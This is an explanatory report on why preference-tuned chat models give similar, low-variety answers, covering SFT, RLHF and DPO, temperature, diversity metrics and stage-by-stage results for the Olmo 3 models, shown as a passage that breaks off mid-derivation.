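# Why preference-tuned language models sound alike, and how they can be steered away from a generic voice

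## How chat models are trained and how variety is measured

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained to answer requests in conversation. They tend to answer the same request with similar phrasing, similar ideas and often a similar stance each time, even where many different answers would be good. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, usually varies more. Researchers call this drop in variety "diversity loss", "mode collapse" or "diversity collapse", and they widely attribute it to post-training, which is all the training after the base model.

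In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues give a chat model the request "Tell me a joke about coffee" five times. It tells the same joke each time, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. In a post about the work, Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT giving identical coffee jokes.

This is odd, because a language model draws each answer at random from a probability distribution that it learned from an enormous body of text. That text contains many coffee jokes, so five draws should produce several of them, and no one set out to train a model that tells only one.

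### From base model to chat model

A base model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for the model, seen as a distribution over texts. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes in those can change it a lot. If the model gives each token of a twenty-token joke a probability of 0.9, it produces that exact joke in about 12 draws out of 100. At 0.99 per token, it produces the joke in about 82.

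Base models make poor assistants. Given a question, one may well continue with five more questions, as a web page might. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model an explicit interface for following instructions, which early base models lacked, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The developer collects prompts with example answers and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable, by lowering the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, hired labellers wrote the example answers. Much of the material now comes from other chat models, so a new model's voice can come partly from older models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes about 2.2 million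 SFT examples behind one version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources.

After SFT comes preference tuning. People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). So the SFT model writes two answers to a prompt and a rater picks one. The record of that choice is a preference pair: the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. To turn many such pairs into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference:

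$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps a difference of 0 to a chance of 50 percent, a difference of 1 to 73 percent and a difference of 2 to 88 percent. A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. If raters split 60 to 40 over two answers, the reward model should learn a gap of about 0.4 between them. The gap would be the same whether 60 percent of raters firmly preferred the first answer or every rater was unsure and chose it 60 percent of the time.

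Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to write answers with high scores, at a price for straying:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}_x(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's own answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which the tuning starts. $\mathrm{KL}_x$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the prompt $x$, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers that the tuned model writes. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as the tuned model concentrates on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and in this report a small $\beta$ means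 a weak penalty. Some papers use the inverse, so their values must be converted before comparing.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers, such as the coffee joke. But a small difference in reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over sixteen jokes and the tuned model always tells the same one. The divergence is then $\log 16$, about 2.8. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues chose in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), the penalty is about 0.14. The objective is therefore higher for the single joke than for the even spread once that joke's reward is more than 0.14 above the average of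 the sixteen. On the Bradley-Terry scale, raters comparing two answers that far apart would pick the higher-scoring one about 53 times in 100.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which ties each answer's probability to its reward, and Rafailov and colleagues turn this around to express the reward through the model: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts two scores, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the preference pairs:

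$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Training starts with $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where the bracket is zero and the loss assigns each answer in a pair a 50 percent chance of being preferred. Each step then pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, with the strongest push on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. The weight $\beta$ still controls how close the model stays to the reference model. For the model to express a 73 percent preference, the bracket must reach 1, which requires the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ from their value under the reference model. That factor is 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta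 = 0.1$.

Many developers now add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer, such as a piece of mathematics or code, is correct. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open family, as trained with SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. According to Karouzos and colleagues, this last stage has no KL penalty in Olmo 3.

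### Temperature

One more setting affects variety, and it acts after training. If the model gives a token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T = 1$ uses the model's own distribution. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent at $T = 1$, they become 75 and 25 percent at $T = 2$, and roughly 99 and 1 percent at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100 percent.

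Raising the temperature evens out the odds in every word choice, including choices between sense and nonsense. Higher settings tend to produce incoherent text, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues point out in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a large study of sameness in chat models. The changes may also be superficial. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compares models' emotional norms with people's, a higher temperature made a Mistral model wordier and sloppier about format but hardly changed the ratings it gave. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect on style. Users can't always change the temperature, either. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting one can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

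Differences in sampling settings also make published figures hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues sample at $T = 1$ but set "top-p" to 0.9, which restricts each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability. Karouzos and colleagues use $T = 0.6$ and top-p 0.95 for all their models, although the recommended temperature for their base model is 1. Both choices reduce the variety that the experiments are meant to measure.

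### Measuring variety in sixteen answers

Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. both sample sixteen answers per prompt. The simplest measures of variety are lexical and count the distinct word sequences in such a set, typically one to five words long, with a correction for length because longer texts repeat themselves more. These counts don't detect paraphrase. For example, "time is a river" and "the hours flow past like water" make the same comparison but share almost no words.

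Semantic measures are meant to catch this. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the distance is one minus the similarity. Semantic variety is the average distance over all 120 pairs of the sixteen answers. Lexical and semantic variety can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base version of Olmo 3 to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

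An average distance is hard to picture, however. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a better unit from ecology, the effective number of species. Put the similarities of $n$ answers into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. They are never negative and sum to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy:

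$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. As a simplification, suppose that two answers have similarity 1 if they tell the same joke and 0 otherwise. The nonzero eigenvalues are then each joke's share of the sixteen answers.

| Sixteen answers | Different jokes | Average distance | Vendi score |
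|---|---|---|---|
| One joke, sixteen times | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two jokes, eight times each | 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| One joke twelve times, one twice, two once | 4 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Four jokes, four times each | 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Sixteen different jokes | 16 | 1 | 16 |

The lopsided set of four jokes scores lower than the set of two on average distance, but higher on the Vendi score. Average distance also can't rise much further once a set has four equally common jokes, a weakness that Friedman and Dieng criticise.

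In real embeddings, two answers to the same prompt have a high similarity even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a length and a register. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, report a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs, against about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. If every pair of sixteen different jokes had a similarity of 0.7, their Vendi score would be 3.9 rather than 16. The average of about 3.4 that Karouzos and colleagues report for their base model, using a different embedding model, may therefore reflect more variety than it seems to. The most useful comparison would be a matched set of human answers, which nobody has yet supplied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but dropped it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from chat models.

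Another way to measure variety is to count ideas instead of using embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to in each of 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, but the effective number of comparisons was 6.2 because some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9.

### Which variety, and whose

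All these measures need a pool of answers, and what they measure depends on how the pool is chosen. Sixteen answers to one prompt show whether a model repeats itself. Kirk and colleagues also take one answer to each of 500 prompts, which detects a voice that persists across requests. Pooling answers from several models tests whether the models resemble one another. If fifteen models each repeated a different joke, each would look collapsed on its own, but the pool would still contain fifteen jokes. Jiang and colleagues found overlap between models too. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing the same line of phone cases.

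Answers can vary in style, which covers wording, tone and layout, or in viewpoint, which covers what they claim or value. Sixteen answers on whether cities should ban cars could share one bulleted layout and disagree completely, or differ in voice and all reach the same cautious verdict. Embedding distance mixes the two kinds of variety. A closer test of viewpoint uses a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and counts contradictions as variety. On PRISM, a dataset that includes contested topics, the phrasing of Olmo 3's reasoning version converged, yet its answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this was a real range of views or incoherence.

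A model's default is what it writes when the prompt names no style or viewpoint, and its steerability is how well it adopts one on request. The coffee joke is a default. When Zhang and colleagues ask for five jokes with their probabilities, the model gives five different jokes. But changing the request may alter the wording more than the ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told fifteen models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of dimensions that each model's answers spanned in embedding space rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average. The effective number of ideas went from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

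## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training

Studies that compare models stage by stage find that variety drops during preference tuning, but in the model family that researchers have followed most closely, most of the loss comes earlier. Researchers suspected preference tuning early on because it rewards the model for writing what raters like best, which may be the same answer every time. They expected SFT to preserve variety because it trains a model to imitate examples, and varied examples should produce a varied model.

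### The early dispute over RLHF

In 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which documents odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. When asked whether bugs are real, the model kept replying that there is no one answer to this question, and it gave many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99 percent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The base model davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest.

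Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the answers about bugs. At 1.9 they became incoherent, but they followed the same template until the first piece of nonsense. When Janus altered an answer halfway through and let the model continue, the model usually returned to the same closing sentence, which left it to each individual to decide whether bugs are real.

The best-known evidence against RLHF came from text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF. Janus learned this from several sources after publishing the post and changed its title, which had blamed RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on samples that raters scored highly, so raters' preferences may still have played a part through the choice of examples. When colleagues of Janus tried text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, they found no consistent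 difference between base and tuned models.

In a controlled comparison in 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on human-written summaries, then by RLHF on the choices of human raters. Sixteen summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF than after SFT, in both wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts also varied less after RLHF, though the difference was smaller. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence of a style that persists whatever the input. A measure based on contradictions between summaries showed no meaningful difference, but contradictions are rarely desirable in summaries of the same post.

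The experiment is small and old, but unlike in later ones, people both wrote the examples and made the choices, so the habits of an existing chat model had no obvious way to affect the results. It is therefore good evidence that preference tuning can remove variety by itself.

In the same experiment, raising β made the summaries both worse and less varied, even though it should have held the model closer to the more varied SFT model. When Kirk and colleagues drew sixteen summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept only the one with the highest reward, variety across posts was at least as high as under plain SFT on the measures of wording and meaning. The uniform style therefore came from training the model to maximize the reward, not from choosing summaries by reward.

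On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspect this is because their measures suit short texts better than long answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT examples for that task came from text-davinci-003, a model that had already gone through RLHF, so the SFT model may have learned a narrowed style before its own preference tuning began. The study also did not measure how much variety the base models had lost by the end of SFT.

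The loss also depends on where in the text one measures variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. A model can have several likely choices for every word and still reach the same ending each time.

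### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Researchers can measure variety at every stage from the base model onwards only if the developer releases every intermediate version, as the developers of Olmo 3 do. Karouzos and colleagues tested thirteen versions, each with about 7 billion parameters, on fifteen tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions.

The versions follow three routes from one base model. The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct line answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero versions go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before measuring, so their figures cover only the final answers. The table shows average semantic variety as a percentage of the base model's, with the change at each stage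 in brackets.

| After | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38 (−62) | 62 (−38) |
| DPO | 34 (−4) | 39 (−23) |
| Verifiable rewards | 38 (+4) | 34 (−5) |

The RL-Zero versions keep 93 percent.

In the Think line, the whole net loss of variety occurs at SFT, before any training on preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues point to where the SFT examples came from. About 2.3 million of them came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whereas the Instruct examples came from a broader set of sources.

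The Instruct line's figure of −38 is easy to misread, however, because its SFT starts from the Think model after SFT, which has only 38 percent of the base model's variety. This second round of SFT, on the broader examples, raises that to 62 percent. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a collapsed model.

DPO removes 23 points from the Instruct line, more than a third of the variety that remained before it, and 4 points from the Think line, about a tenth. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how DPO learns. When a model's output has already narrowed, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it would write anyway, so DPO has little difference to widen. On this account, the loss from DPO depends partly on which training stages come before it, and a developer who applied it to a more varied model might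 see a larger drop. The preference data were not purely human, because a GPT model judged some of the Instruct pairs.

RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning does not have to collapse a model's variety, at least when the rewards are for checkable results and there is no KL penalty. It doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause, since these versions were not trained on preferences. They are also weaker models, solving 50 to 61 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K at the first attempt, against 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct. The loss of variety also depends on the kind of reward. Versions rewarded for passing code tests kept 88 percent of the base model's variety, and a version rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99 percent.

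Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the sameness by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy dropped by 18 percent on GSM8K and 32 percent on a set of geometry problems, but variety stayed the same on nearly every task. Stories became slightly more varied.

None of this shows that SFT is the original cause. The models that supplied the SFT examples had already gone through post-training, which for the GPT models among them included preference tuning. If preference tuning narrowed their answers, a new model trained to imitate those answers would lose variety too, and the table would attribute that loss to SFT. Separating this inherited loss from an effect of SFT itself would require training the same base model twice on the same prompts, once with answers written by people and once with answers from chat models. The Olmo 3 lines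 include no such pair.

A simpler test that doesn't use embeddings gives a similar division between the stages. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), West and Potts had versions of Llama 3.1 play hide and seek against a program. The program reads the model's probabilities and searches the hiding place the model is most likely to choose, so the share of rounds the model loses is, on average, the probability it gives to that place. With seven places, a player choosing uniformly at random would lose about 14 percent of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 24.5 percent. After Tülu 3's SFT it lost 46.9 percent, after DPO 65.1, and after the full recipe 66.8. SFT and DPO each raised the loss rate by about 20 points, while the last stage added less than 2.

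### Bad answers and good ones

Base models write a lot of bad text that varies widely, so a model that stops producing it will score lower on measures of variety even though nothing worth keeping has been lost.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this explains most of the drop. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on questions that allow several good answers, such as who the greatest woman in history is. On a set of controversial questions, the chat model's answers were eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, against 2.21 for the base model's. When they found something in the base model's answers that the chat model had left out, GPT-4 tended to rate the answer containing it, in one case a block of computer data, as unhelpful.

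The controversial questions also show how much viewpoints vary, because each has a yes or no answer. The base model usually took one side, which varied across answers to the same question, while the chat model usually presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where the range of views appears across many answers, to Overton pluralism, where it appears within each answer.

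The shift helps someone who reads a single answer to learn about a controversy. But "there is something to be said on both sides" is also a stance, and a model that always takes it is very uniform by default. Janus's answers about bugs took this stance. A user who wants the best case for one side, or a researcher who wants answers that reflect the spread of opinion in a population, loses something that a helpfulness score would not measure. The score came from GPT-4, which is itself a preference-tuned model.

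When a program can check the answers, researchers can measure how much of the lost variety comes from removing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all sixteen answers to a prompt with the variety among the correct ones. If tuning only removed mistakes, the correct answers would stay as varied as before. The results depended heavily on the task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about format, 83 percent of the loss remained after they excluded the wrong answers. The share was 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, and 38 percent and under 10 percent on two sets of programming exercises. Even the last figure may understate the remaining loss, because a comparison of the structure of correct programs, which does not use embeddings, found the Think model's programs unusually alike.

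The narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. On GSM8K, majority voting adds 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to that of the Think model, whose sixteen answers are nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, it lowers every model's accuracy.

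Stories have no correct answer, so this method can't divide up their loss of variety. For a typical story prompt, the base model's sixteen attempts had a Vendi score of 6.9, or about seven effectively different stories. The finished Think and Instruct models both scored about 2.6, yet a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety and won about half its comparisons with the base model, so its stories were no better by this measure.

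The individual stories did improve, but the judge compared them two at a time, so it could not mark down a plot for being the one the model always writes. Human raters who compare pairs of answers have the same limitation. Counting distinct phrases would also miss the loss of plot variety, because the wording of the stories became more varied.

The models lost more variety on contested questions than on stories. On PRISM, the Think line lost 78 percent of its semantic variety, though its answers still contradicted one another. The Instruct line's answers came to agree more often than they disagreed, so its positions became more alike, as did its phrasing.

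### Favourites that are already in the base model

West and Potts asked base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 valid replies from each. The tuned versions strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's. But 7 was also the base model's most common answer, by a small margin. This suggests that post-training exaggerates biases the base model already has.

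Fortier and colleagues make the fullest case that most of the variety is lost by the end of SFT. They sampled the SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, drawing fifty answers to each of a hundred open-ended requests. The answers were already very similar after SFT, and the later stages made them only a little more so. The ranking of requests by how uniform their answers were also changed little from one stage to the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

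The small DPO effect that Fortier and colleagues found seems to conflict with the 23 points that Karouzos and colleagues report for the Instruct line. The difference in tasks may explain much of this, because Karouzos and colleagues found the largest DPO losses in summaries and in reasoning about code, which the open-ended requests hardly cover. The similarity scores also need careful interpretation. Fortier and colleagues stress that most requests scored above 0.7 after SFT, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed, using the same embedding model, that two answers expressing different ideas typically score about 0.7.

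In training experiments by Fortier and colleagues, a model that learned a format also picked up a preference for particular metaphors. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples, many from question-and-answer forums, plus 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they meant to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then asked the model for a hundred metaphors on each topic. For every topic except hope, one comparison stood out, though it had appeared nowhere in the metaphor examples.

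Next they added a single training example for each topic. When the example used the comparison that the model already favoured, that comparison rose to between 48 and 92 percent of answers. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison made up only 1 to 12 percent. Implausible examples had no effect. After training on an example that called time a sandwich, the model still called time a river in 48 percent of its answers.

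Fortier and colleagues conclude from this that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. That conclusion is too strong, because in their own follow-up the model learned the implausible example from just five to seven copies. A commercial SFT set contains millions of examples, and if much of it comes from a few chat models, the phrases those models use most will appear far more than seven times.

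The last experiment involved no training. When the Llama base model completed the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", its metaphors varied widely and included a rubber band and a worm. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, as an assistant might, 87 percent of the model's metaphors compared time to a river. With the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the most common comparison was to a thief, in 85 and 76 percent of cases.

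One possible explanation is that a base model has learned many kinds of text, some much more predictable than others. It infers from the opening which kind it is continuing, and a helpful assistant's reply is one of the predictable kinds. Post-training would then keep the model in that register permanently. Consistent with this, Lake and colleagues found that when prompted with a few example answers and some hints about content, a base model could produce answers as similar to a chat model's as the chat model's answers were to each other.

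Base models may learn what an assistant sounds like from web text, which has contained a great deal of chat-model output since late 2022. Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the other models, and Fortier and colleagues suspect this is because it saw more assistant-like text in pretraining. If so, even a base model can inherit the effects of earlier preference tuning, and comparing a model before and after its own tuning no longer isolates the effect of preference tuning.

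Post-training can change which answer is most common, as well as how often it appears. In Llama's base model, the most common metaphor for language was a bridge, at 21 percent. After fine-tuning with the food metaphors, it was a map, at 34 percent. This evidence is narrow because it covers metaphors about only five topics, and the fine-tuning used only one base model.

These results rule out preference tuning as the only cause of convergence, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that it strengthens preferences the model already has. Kirk and colleagues' summaries and the hide-and-seek results both support the weaker claim, because in each case preference tuning came after SFT and narrowed the model further. Fortier and colleagues also cite Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), who found in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* that post-training reduces the variety of concepts that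 models express.

### Similarity between companies

Rival companies use different raters and reward models. If each model's habits came only from its own preference tuning, models from different companies would probably have different habits.

Jiang and colleagues found a good deal of overlap when they collected fifty answers from each of 25 models to a hundred open-ended requests from real users. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family at 0.82. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models returned identical sentences.

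These numbers are less striking when the baseline is different answers to the same request instead of answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained many of the original answers and picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how they sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues report 61 percent for all pairs of answers to the same request, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times as high, a considerable difference but much smaller than the one in the original comparison with unrelated requests. The lower end of the range between models, 0.71, is about what two different ideas would score.

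Jiang and colleagues also took the fifty most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight, so the models' answers overlap but still differ from model to model. The count would be one if every model had its own distinct answer, and about 22, by Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate, if nothing in the answers indicated which model wrote them.

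The dispute over models' metaphors for time is partly about how to describe the answers. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters in their plot, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the answers from 43 of the original models, 90 percent mentioned a river, 3 percent used weaving, and there were many rarer comparisons. One dominant metaphor instead of two hardly makes the models look more original. Models' answers are too varied on some tasks, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, though, so the models may only be reproducing a human habit.

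The overlap between different companies' models could come from similar web text, SFT examples from the same few chat models, or raters who share the same tastes, so it does not show which stage of training is responsible. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible explanations but do not test them. The overlap does cast doubt on the idea that a user can restore variety simply by consulting several models.

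### Rewriting what people have written

Many people use a chat model to polish their own writing, which already has a voice and a point of view. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested how this polishing affects the voice. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release, under neutral instructions such as "rephrase". They then scored the complexity of each text and compared how widely the scores varied before and after rewriting.

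The variance of writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent across datasets and models, with some exceptions. The largest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, which halved the variance from 0.0091 to 0.0045. But when the same model corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. The models are now several generations old. All of them had been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show which stage of training made them write this way.

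The rewriting also made writers' traits harder to identify. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess traits such as age group, gender, political affiliation and personality from people's original writing. On the rewritten versions, the classifiers' accuracy scores fell by about 0.05 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, though they still did better than chance. They more often mistook younger writers for older ones, women for men and Republicans for Democrats. So the rewriting moved people's styles towards a particular kind of writer as well as making them more alike.

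Published writing also shows signs of lost variety, but this evidence is weaker. In Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts, the monthly variance of complexity declined after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The variance among abstracts was already declining before the release, and it declined faster afterward. For the news articles, the estimated share of AI-written text did not significantly predict the changes in variance.

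Sourati and colleagues regard the loss as stylistic because the meaning survived. In 87 percent of comparisons, the original and rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95. But embeddings can miss a change of position when a text keeps its topic and most of its words. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a study of how people write with these models, in which extensive use led to a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer.

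## Why maximising a reward concentrates the output

Preference tuning tends to strengthen the answers a model already favours, and much of this effect can be predicted from the RLHF objective. One can work out exactly which model would score highest on that objective. At common settings, that model puts almost all its probability on a few answers, and sometimes on just one.

### The ideal model

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the ideal model. Take the RLHF objective for a single prompt and add a term $\lambda\big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\big)$, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Then differentiate with respect to the probability of one answer, and set the result to zero:

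$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The ideal model is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible text, but it cancels when one compares two answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on this comparison:

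$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose the reference model tells two jokes equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, a gap at which raters would pick the better joke about 52 times in 100. With β = 0.1, the ideal model tells the better joke $e$ times as often as the other, or about 2.7 times. With β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the ratio is $e^{100}$, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, so no user would ever see the other joke. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness doesn't solve this problem, because the ratio still grows exponentially with the reward gap.

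The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because the formula uses only the ratio of reward to β. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

If two jokes have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model tells one good joke 30 percent of the time, an equally good one 2 percent of the time, and bad jokes the rest of the time. As β shrinks, the bad jokes disappear and the good ones approach 94 and 6 percent, which keeps their ratio at 15 to 1. The rarer joke becomes three times as common, but it still turns up only about once in sixteen answers.

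When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the ideal model favours. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, one answer has reward 1.0, and another has reward 0.75 but is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The two are equally likely in the ideal model at β ≈ 0.13, and their probabilities stay within a factor of three of each other only while β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. Below that range the higher-reward answer is more than three times as likely as the other, and above it the reverse is true.

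The exponential factor may also help explain why, in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, variety survived when they picked the best of sixteen SFT summaries by reward but not when they trained on the same reward. Picking the best of sixteen can make a summary at most sixteen times as likely as it was, a limit that training doesn't have.

### A narrow target

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a narrow model is often the correct solution to the problem that developers pose. For each prompt, the RLHF objective equals

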